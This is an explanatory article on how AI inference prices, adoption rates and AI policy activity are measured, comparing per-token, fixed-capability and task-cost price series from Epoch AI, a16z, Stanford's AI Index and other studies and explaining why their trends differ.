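# Measured trends in AI inference prices, adoption and policy activity

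## What the price, adoption and policy figures count

Researchers, companies and governments track the spread of artificial intelligence by what it costs to run an AI model, how many firms and people use one, and how much governments legislate about it. Forecasters use the same figures to estimate when an AI ability will become cheap and how governments will react. Figures that seem to measure the same thing often differ, sometimes severalfold, and much of the difference comes from definitions. Analysts using different definitions can correctly report opposite price trends for the same market in the same month.

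### Models, tokens and charges

Most of these figures concern large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in response. A company trains a model once, at great expense. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, which costs money each time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which creators train the models, inference providers operate the computers that run them, and aggregators such as OpenRouter resell access to many models through one connection. Businesses typically buy through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model.

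Providers charge for inference by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. The count also depends on the model, because each model has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer in its Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A customer who switches to one of those models can therefore pay up to 35% more to process the same document, even if the price per token is the same.

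An inference bill includes several charges, including those for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. Output usually costs more because a model can read a prompt in a single pass but must generate its answer step by step. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that some models generate before the visible answer. OpenAI bills them as output but does not show customers the raw reasoning. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, so the customer sees about a seventh of the output it pays for.

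Caching can lower the price of input that a customer sends repeatedly, such as long instructions or a document. The provider stores the processed text and charges less for reusing it. On Opus 5.5, reused text costs a twentieth of the normal input price, after a surcharge for storing it. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session costs 58 cents without caching and about 43 cents when four fifths of the input comes from the cache.

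Who may sell a model also affects its price. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a 2026 paper, defines a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. For an open-weight model, the developer releases the complete weights (the numbers learned in training), the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. The creator of a closed model decides who sells it, but anyone with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so rival hosts undercut one another. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore expect open-weight prices to be close to the cost of computing, and treat the decline in those prices as the better guide to technical progress.

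Analysts compare prices across models of different quality using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level science questions. Scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Developers may train on the test questions, accidentally or deliberately, and Demirer and colleagues caution that a rise from 20 to 21 on an index may not be worth as much as a rise from 60 to 61.

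### Four quantities called "the price of AI"

The list price is the published price per million tokens for a given model, and it varies with the type of token and the speed of service. In 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output in the standard service, half as much for work that can wait, and twice as much in a fast mode. Analysts usually combine input and output prices into one weighted average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a ratio of three input tokens to one output token, which it took from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At that ratio, GPT-6 Astra costs $20 per million tokens. The current version of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* instead assumes seven cached tokens and two ordinary input tokens for each output token, which gives $7.70 for the same model. A data series that switched from the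 first ratio to the second would therefore show a fall of more than 60% even if OpenAI's prices had not changed.

Discounts also make it less clear what counts as a list price. Anthropic states in its rate card that promotional pricing is not a list price, but OpenAI's table included a promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol among its standard prices.

The effective price is total spending divided by total tokens bought, across all models and discounts. Demirer and colleagues approximate it for OpenRouter by averaging model prices, weighted by the number of tokens bought from each model. They could not observe cached tokens, so their figure leaves out caching discounts. Because the effective price depends on which models people buy, it can hold steady while every level of quality gets cheaper, if buyers keep moving to better models.

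The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which some model reaches a set benchmark score. Epoch AI picks a threshold, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. Among the models that meet it, Epoch keeps each one that is cheaper than all those released before it. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of price over time, and the slope gives the rate of decline. The price series covers different models over time, and the cheapest one may have few customers.

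Task cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model needs to finish the task. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its per-token series because they generate so many more tokens that comparing per-token prices would be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues instead price the whole benchmark run, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens.

A hypothetical example shows how much the four can differ. A firm pays for summaries of 100,000 contracts a month. It uses model A in the first year and switches in the second to model B, which reasons at length and writes better summaries. Model C, a small new model, matches A's benchmark score, but the firm does not use it.

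| | Model A, first year | Model B, second year | Model C, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $4 | $1 |
| Tokens per contract | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per contract | 2.0 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Monthly bill | $2,000 | $3,200 | $200 |

Even if A's maker never changes its list price, the firm's effective price has fallen from $10 to $4 and the fixed-capability price from $10 to $1, while the cost per contract and the monthly bill have both risen by 60%. Model C is the one to track for forecasting when summaries of last year's quality become affordable, and model B for forecasting the firm's budget. In real data, Gundlach and colleagues find that a given score gets cheaper to reach while the most capable models get more expensive to run.

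### Annual factors and halving times

Sources state price declines as multiples, percentages, half-lives or logarithms, and comparing them takes a common form. An annual factor F means that a price falls to 1/F of its level in a year. After t years the price is the starting price divided by F to the power t. Setting the result equal to one half and solving for t gives the halving time:

halving time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln F

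A price that falls by a factor of 10 a year, or 90%, halves about every 3.6 months. A price that falls by a factor of 3 a year, or 67%, halves about every 7.6 months.

Half-lives can be converted to annual factors of decline, and vice versa. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives half-lives of 1.10 and 1.55 years for two segments of the market, or annual declines by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6. The natural log of the main index in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) falls by 0.51 a year, so the index falls by a factor of about 1.7 (e^0.51) a year and halves about every 16 months.

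Factors also combine by multiplication and division. If the price per token falls by a factor of 10 while the tokens needed per task triple, the cost per task falls by a factor of only 3.3. In the contract example, the price fell by a factor of 2.5 but token use rose fourfold, so the cost went up.

Annualising a short record is risky. A price that falls to a third of its starting level in three months has an annual factor of 81, because the calculation repeats that fall for three more quarters. When a factor is very large, it is worth checking how many months of data it is based on.

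### Adoption rates and intensity of use

An adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or people that count as using AI under some definition. The definition has to settle who is in the denominator, what qualifies as use, and over what period. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares three American and international measures that differ on all of these:

- The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks.
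- Ramp, a company whose customers run their business spending through its platform, counts a customer as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product.
- The consultancy McKinsey asks respondents in 97 countries whether their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. More than a third of them work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

The resulting adoption rates for 2026 range from about 20% to nearly 90%. Ramp's method misses firms whose staff use only free AI tools and counts firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

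A headline adoption rate could also be the share of firms that use AI, the share of workers whose employer uses it, or the share of workers who use it themselves, and these can differ widely. Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. If 200 people at the large firm use it themselves, the rate among workers is 20%.

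Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses or spends, for example in tokens or dollars per employee. An adoption rate counts a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that runs AI agents all day. Once most firms have adopted AI in some minimal sense, the rate has little room to rise, and further growth shows up only in intensity. Token counts are an awkward measure of intensity because a new tokenizer or a longer chain of reasoning can raise them without any extra work getting done. Spending changes with prices as well as with use.

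### Bills, laws, strategies and mentions

Policy activity means countable government output on AI, and the usual measures differ in how much effort that output takes. A bill is a proposal, and in most legislatures a member can introduce one with little effort and little hope of passage. A law has passed and binds someone, but a tally counts an act that commissions a study the same as one that regulates a whole industry. National strategies set out aims and sometimes budgets, usually without creating legal duties. Mentions, the number of times legislators refer to AI in debates or proceedings, measure only attention. It is normal for bills or mentions to surge while only a handful of laws pass.

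Counts of AI legislation depend on counting rules as much as price figures do. Whoever compiles them has to decide whether a defence budget with one clause on AI is an "AI law", and whether to count identical bills in two chambers once or twice.

Many charts also confuse yearly counts with running totals. If a legislature passes 20 AI laws in one year, 10 in the next and 5 in the third, the yearly count falls by three quarters while the running total rises from 20 to 30 to 35. A running total can fall only if the compiler subtracts repealed or expired laws, so a rising total is not evidence that legislators are passing laws faster.

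### Who produces the figures, and with what interest

Statistical offices such as the Census Bureau have no AI product to sell and no stake in whether the adoption rate is high or low, but their figures depend on how the questionnaire is worded. The Bureau broadened its AI question in November 2025, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Epoch AI publishes its data and code, so others can rerun its analysis. Its reputation depends on forecasters and policymakers finding its trends useful, which may lead it to favour quantities that change smoothly over time. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has produced the AI Index report annually since 2017. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) explains that a steering committee drawn from universities and industry leads the report. The Index is one of the main sources for counts of AI laws and mentions of AI,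 but it also compiles much of its data from other sources, including adoption and price figures. If the Index agrees with another source, that may just be because both used the same data.

Payment companies and marketplaces see real transactions, which surveys do not, but only those of their own customers. They also have commercial interests. Ramp gets publicity when journalists quote its index, and OpenRouter takes a fee on what its users spend, so it gains when the market grows. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* has four authors, three of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell inference. Those ties helped the study get usage records from Microsoft's cloud service that outsiders rarely see.

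The AI laboratories set the list prices, hold the most detailed usage logs, and choose which usage data to release. OpenAI is right to advise that a lower price per token need not mean a lower total cost, but it also has a commercial interest in this advice because its best models are expensive per token.

Investors also publish figures. The venture capital firm a16z, which backs AI companies, published a widely quoted series showing prices falling about tenfold a year. It conceded that its method was "far from perfect", partly because developers can train models on the benchmark it used. Benaich is also an investor, at Air Street Capital, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. These interests affect which numbers get published and which definition the headline uses, though they don't by themselves make a number wrong.

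## Price per token at a fixed benchmark score

The best-known figures for falling AI prices, from "ten times a year" to "280-fold", are fixed-capability prices. To build such a series, analysts list the record-low prices among models that reach a set score, usually that of a well-known model, and fit a straight line to them on a logarithmic scale:

ln P = a − bt

Here P is the price per million tokens, t is time in years, a sets the starting level and b is the rate of decline, so the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. Analysts use the logarithm of the price because it follows a straight line when the price falls by the same factor every year.

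### From "LLMflation" to six benchmarks

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) popularised this approach with the a16z series that showed prices falling tenfold a year. For each month, it tracked the cheapest model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta's open-weight Llama family that reached a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B did so for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or tenfold a year. The price of a score of 83, first reached by GPT-4 in March 2023, had fallen 62-fold, or about 12-fold a year. The best models had not become cheaper. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

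In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of maths problems, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They set a new threshold each time a model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, and reported a trend only if it had at least four prices. Across the 21 trends they reported, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

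The two studies give similar rates where they overlap. For GPT-3's score on MMLU, Epoch's fitted prices fall by a factor of about 12 per year, close to Appenzeller's factor of ten. Epoch's median is higher mainly because Epoch added harder thresholds and more recent periods.

### A worked example: GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a low bar on a test where guessing among four answers gets about 25%. Epoch AI had no direct result for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 and assumed that it matched the June version. Six models set record lows at that score or better:

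| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on Epoch's fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

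The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold per year. Epoch's line falls about 40-fold per year because it is also based on the four prices between the first and last. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large cost three to four times the line's value, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost much less. These high early prices and low later prices make the line steeper, so it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

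Neither rate describes the path of the price well. The price fell 46-fold in under eleven weeks, from late February to mid-May 2024, and then by only about 8% over the next seven months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which uses a different price dataset, also reports a structural break in May 2024. A buyer who expected the price to keep falling 40-fold a year after May would have budgeted about 1.5 cents per million tokens for December, an eighth of what Phi 4 cost.

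### The 280-fold fall

The most widely quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). GPT-3.5 scored 64.8 on MMLU and cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B beat that score for $0.07 per million tokens, a fall of more than 280-fold. The report gives the period as "approximately 18 months", but the two dates are about 22 months apart. Over 22 months, the price fell by a factor of about 21 per year. Using 18 months instead gives a factor of about 43, roughly double the true rate.

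Both endpoints of the 280-fold figure in Stanford's report also appear in Epoch AI's table, and the report's next sentence gives Epoch's range of 9 to 900. The 280-fold figure therefore does not independently confirm Epoch's results.

The figure also depends heavily on its starting date. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored higher than GPT-3.5 and cost $2 per million tokens, so the first tenfold fall took about three months. From then until October 2024 the price fell 29-fold, or about 8-fold a year. Epoch's line through all seven record lows gives a fall of about 16-fold a year.

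*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 600-fold price fall, from $60 for GPT-3 to $0.10 for input to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The annual rate again depends on the start date. The paper dates the $60 price to June 2020, which makes the fall only about 4-fold a year, while Appenzeller dates it to November 2021, when GPT-3 became publicly accessible. The comparison doesn't hold the benchmark score fixed either.

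### Thresholds, short windows and single models

Epoch's slowest and fastest lines differ by a factor of 100. The fitted prices in Epoch AI's table give these rates for six of the 21 lines:

| Score to match | Period | Prices on the line | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | March 2023 – October 2024 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-3 on MMLU | November 2021 – October 2024 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | March 2023 – December 2024 | 6 | 40 |
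| GPT-4o in Chatbot Arena | May 2024 – February 2025 | 5 | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | June 2024 – February 2025 | 4 | 250 |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | May 2024 – December 2024 | 4 | 900 |

The highest rates come from the shortest periods. The 900-fold annual rate is based on a fall of about 60-fold in seven months. If that trend continued to November 2026, a million tokens would cost less than a millionth of a dollar, but the lowest input price in the *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* data, which run into 2026, is one cent.

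The 900-fold annual decline also depends on a single model's score. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, matched GPT-4o's 53% at a price of $0.12. The cheapest earlier model to reach that score, Gemini 1.5 Pro, cost $2.19. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the later models in Epoch's table would have given an annual decline of about 150-fold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold is three points higher, at 56%, which excludes Phi 4, and the price of reaching it falls by a factor of about 250 a year. Epoch puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around three points, so the gap between 250 and 900 could be due to measurement error in one score.

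The 21 lines are also not independent, because they share a pool of 36 distinct prices. Phi 4 is the last point on nine of them, and two Gemini models are the last points on ten more. If any of these three models was unusually cheap, or its benchmark score overstated its ability, several lines are too steep. The median of 50 therefore rests on less evidence than 21 independent trends would provide.

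Keeping only record lows also hides periods when prices don't fall. No model in Epoch's data beat the $0.07 price for GPT-3.5's MMLU score between October 2024 and February 2025, but those four months don't affect the slope because the line ends at the last record. A method that recorded the lowest available price every month, as Appenzeller's chart does, would include them.

The sources also differ in which prices they count as available, though this matters less. When the developer of an open-weight model doesn't offer its own API, Epoch uses the median price across hosts, while Appenzeller looks for the cheapest. Llama 3.2 3B therefore costs $0.08 in Epoch's table and $0.06 in Appenzeller's post. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at open-weight models separately and finds smaller price falls that vary less with model quality.

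Epoch found that the fastest price declines were also the most recent. When it excluded models released before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times per year, even for scores that models had first reached earlier. Epoch took this as a sign that price declines had accelerated, but warned that the fastest ones might not persist. The GPQA example shows that prices did fall faster in spring 2024. But excluding older models also leaves each trend line with a shorter period and fewer prices, which makes extreme rates more likely, so the 200-fold figure is weak evidence about price declines in any later year.

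### Models tuned to benchmarks

A fixed score represents a fixed level of ability only if it means the same for old, expensive models as for new, cheap ones. A model trained on the test questions, or on material chosen with the test in mind, can reach the score before it has the ability the score is supposed to represent. If newer models benefit more from such training than older ones, the measured price falls faster than the price of that ability. Epoch AI observed that using knowledge of benchmarks to guide training seemed to have become more common since 2024, the period in which it found the fastest price falls.

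Phi 4's relative standing depends on the benchmark. In Epoch's data, it matched or beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and on both sets of maths problems, but in Chatbot Arena it ranked below GPT-4 Turbo, a model released 13 months earlier. The price of GPT-4o-level performance therefore fell by a factor of about 900 per year when measured by GPQA Diamond, and about 180 per year when measured by Chatbot Arena votes. This difference doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned Phi 4 to the tests, because a small model can be better at exam questions than at conversation, and voters may respond to style as well as substance.

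Developers commonly make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate the output of a larger model. This may widen the gap between test scores and general ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the fast price falls may partly be an artefact of measuring ability with benchmarks.

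*The Price of Intelligence* estimates how much suspect benchmarks can change a price trend. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale, with ten of them as anchors to connect older and newer models. It then checks whether models from different periods score differently on an anchor than their overall ability predicts, which would be consistent with contamination. Six of the nine anchors it could test showed this pattern.

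Removing the six suspect anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But under two of the study's three treatments of measurement error, the estimated price decline shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 a year in logs, which divides the annual factor by 1.5 to 1.7. Under the third, it shrank by 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The price index depends on how much better new models are, as well as on which model is better, and the measured improvement was only about half as large without those anchors.

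The correction doesn't apply directly to Epoch's lines because the index in *The Price of Intelligence* covers models of all qualities, while a threshold line can change sharply when one cheap model's score rises or falls by a point. This probably makes threshold lines more exposed to tuning, but no one has published an equivalent correction for them.

### Tokens per answer, and Epoch's later caveat

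A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs to answer. Epoch AI compared six of its trends with the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the run fell by a factor of 200 a year and the price per token by a factor of 400. But Epoch had excluded reasoning models, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens used and find that the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, starting in April 2024.

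Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) listed the price study among Epoch's ten most popular short pieces of the year and commented that, if the trends held, any existing AI capability would soon be very cheap. Eight weeks later, Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's Insights team, wrote in a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the price series "isn't ideal evidence" for the cost of reaching a given capability. Denain's reasons were that it leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer output is valuable, and that it is "probably" unusually vulnerable to contamination and to developers aiming for benchmark scores. Denain estimated that the cost falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year, compared with the study's median of 50.

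Epoch AI does not appear to have extended the per-token series beyond early 2025. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, tracks chip performance per dollar but has no headline figure for inference prices. The closest successor is *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) by Emberson, who also writes for Epoch, and Roodman. It applies the threshold method to the cost of completing tasks and finds that this cost has fallen by a factor of about 13 per year since 2023.

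The best evidence on prices per token after early 2025 is the index in *The Price of Intelligence*, which fell by a factor of only about 1.7 a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. It covers the whole market, so the lowest price for a particular score could still have fallen in those months. But the lowest prices in the same data also fell more slowly than the threshold studies report, so Epoch's rates from 2024 are a poor guide to prices in 2026.

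## What it costs to complete the same task

Price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning can multiply that number. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares one small model, Qwen-4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 53% to 77% and its average token use from 1,943 to 8,728. At the same price per token, an answer with reasoning therefore cost about 4.5 times as much to generate. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens across the reasoning runs.

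A model with a lower list price can cost more to run on the same task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and found this reversal in 21.8% of the comparisons between two models. The model with the lower list price cost up to 28 times as much as the other. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a count of 336 comparisons, of which about one in three were reversals.

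Small models can use far more tokens per correct answer than large ones. On *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% of the questions right, while Qwen3.5-397B used 26,200 and got 67.5% right. That is about 540,000 tokens per correct answer for the small model and 39,000 for the large one, so the small model's price per token would have to be about one-fourteenth of the large model's for a correct answer to cost the same.

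### How *The Price of Progress* measures task cost

The most detailed study of task costs is *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach and colleagues revised in March 2026. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then calculated the cost of each of Epoch AI's benchmark runs by combining these prices with the token counts Epoch publishes.

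The study covers GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. GPQA Diamond has 138 price points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models. A model whose price changed appears more than once.

For each benchmark, the study fits this equation:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

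Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, where they are harder to achieve. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. A β₂ of −1.67 means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, a year. Unlike a threshold line, the regression uses models at every score, which provides more data, but it assumes that costs fall equally fast at every score.

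The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost, because a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it. This filter makes the decline steeper. An expensive early model stays in the sample because nothing better came before it, while an equally expensive later model drops out. Even if new models were no better on average than old ones, the models left in the sample would get cheaper as more came out. The filtered rate describes the decline for a buyer who always finds the best deal, and the unfiltered rate is closer to the trend across models in general.

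| Benchmark | Sample | Annual factor of decline | 90% interval | Price points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Filtered | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | All models | 3.8 | 2.1–6.8 | 135 |
| AIME | Filtered | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 42 |
| AIME | All models | 7.0 | 3.7–13.2 | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Filtered | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All models | 1.6 | 0.4–6.9 | 21 |

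The study's headline finding is that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That range is rounded from the filtered results for GPQA Diamond and AIME. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three benchmarks to work that businesses pay for, but its interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold annual fall, so the study provides no firm estimate for software work.

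Gundlach and colleagues also divided the GPQA Diamond models into bands by score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the top band, halving about every ten weeks, but only 1.7-fold a year in the bottom band, where they took almost 16 months to halve. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, may have helped the more capable models most. Timing probably matters too. No model had reached the top band in April 2024, so its trend covers a shorter period and starts with the first, often expensive, models to get there.

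### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Each benchmark had only five to seven record holders, so these rates are rough.

Falling costs for a given score and rising costs for the best score are compatible. Suppose the best model costs $100 to run on a benchmark. A year later, another model reaches the same score for $20, but a new record holder does better and costs $300. A buyer who is satisfied with last year's score pays a fifth as much, and a buyer who always uses the best model pays three times as much. If costs fell fivefold at every score, the new record would have cost $1,500 a year earlier, or 15 times as much as the old one. In general:

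annual rise in the record holder's cost = extra cost of the higher score at constant prices ÷ annual factor of decline

The record holder's cost rises whenever the higher score requires more extra spending than a year of price declines can offset.

The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, fell sharply in a year. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a high-compute version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%, at a cost ARC Prize later estimated at $4,500 per task. A year later, ARC Prize reported in a note quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task, about 390 times less. The comparison probably exaggerates the fall in market prices, because the $4,500 figure is an estimate for an unreleased model. GPT-5.2 Pro was also still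 expensive per token, at $168 per million output tokens.

Rising spending also explains part of the progress in scores. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores improved with and without holding the cost of the run constant. For the filtered GPQA Diamond models, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year without this adjustment and 0.68 with it, so about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. For AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment removed less than a fifth of the progress. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and coding performance without directly raising inference costs.

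### Algorithms, hardware and competition

The cost of reaching a given score can fall because sellers accept lower margins, chips get cheaper or developers find more efficient methods. Gundlach and colleagues write in an earlier version of their work that the cause matters because competition can lower prices only to the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer.

To separate the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms, *The Price of Progress* uses the trend for open-weight models as the trend in underlying costs. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year for all filtered models and 4.6-fold for the open-weight ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a factor of about 1.2 for competition. The study divides the open-weight figure by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which gives 3.2 for algorithms. The same steps for AIME give 2.5 for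 competition and 3.3 for algorithms.

The hardware figure makes little difference to this result. The study assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which gives the factor of 1.43. The title of the Epoch AI analysis it cites refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would be a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimates for algorithms to about 3.5.

The filter matters much more. Across all open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4. Cheaper hardware alone would account for a larger fall, so the same calculation would show no progress in algorithms. The factor of three applies only to models that offered the best value when they were released. It also includes everything the hardware adjustment doesn't remove, such as the effects of better training data, distillation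 and more efficient software.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate with a separate study of energy efficiency, which found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that gain took two years, it was about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports a threefold annual change less strongly than it first appears to.

The competition estimate is also uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap almost completely. Developers of closed models may also have made faster technical progress, which this method would count as an effect of competition. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* provides more direct evidence that competition can lower prices quickly. It reports that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, and attributes the change to the open-weight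 model DeepSeek-R1.

### Do open-weight prices follow costs?

The decomposition assumes that open-weight prices are a good guide to costs. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, compared what different hosts charged for the same model around the end of 2024. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cheapest host charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median host about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. Such a wide range is hard to explain if every host charges close to cost, though hosts also differ in speed and reliability.

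The cheapest host's price, which Gundlach and colleagues use, is a better guide. MIRI found that this price rises almost linearly with model size, at $0.03 plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, the formula gives $0.84, close to the actual $0.90. Bigger models need more computing, so this pattern suggests that the lowest prices follow costs. But the cheapest hosts may be losing money to win customers, or running a compressed version of the model without disclosing it.

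*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It found that hosts' prices for many models cluster near the creator's official price, and that the number of parameters alone does not explain them. Hosts may therefore base their prices partly on the official price.

Markups distort the estimated trend only if they change over time, because prices and costs fall at the same rate when the markup is constant. If hosts charged three times their costs in April 2024 and exactly their costs in November 2025, that change alone would lower prices by a factor of about two a year, and the factor for algorithms on GPQA Diamond would be 1.6 instead of 3.2. MIRI's data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether markups changed.

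Margins on closed models had more room to fall. MIRI roughly estimates that OpenAI originally sold GPT-4 for one to ten times the cost of running it.

### Cost per correct answer

The cost of a benchmark run includes the wrong answers. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, instead estimate the expected cost of getting one right:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

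If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, its cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer, is 40 cents. This calculation assumes attempts are independent, and a buyer who relies on retries must also be able to recognise a correct answer.

For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the cost of the cheapest available option, which may be a human expert, and track the average across problems as new models come out. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this average cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

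Part of this decline comes from models solving problems that previously required the expert. An AIME problem costs $15.33 on average when only the expert and Llama 3.1 8B are available, compared with $2.03 when the expert and OpenAI's o3-mini are available. The halving times apply only to the cost above the minimum at which the fitted curve levels off, so the total cost falls more slowly than they suggest.

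The study also shows that models with expensive tokens can make correct answers cheaper. Adding reasoning models to the available options lowered the average cost on AIME by 81%, but made no difference on two-digit addition, where cheap models already did well.

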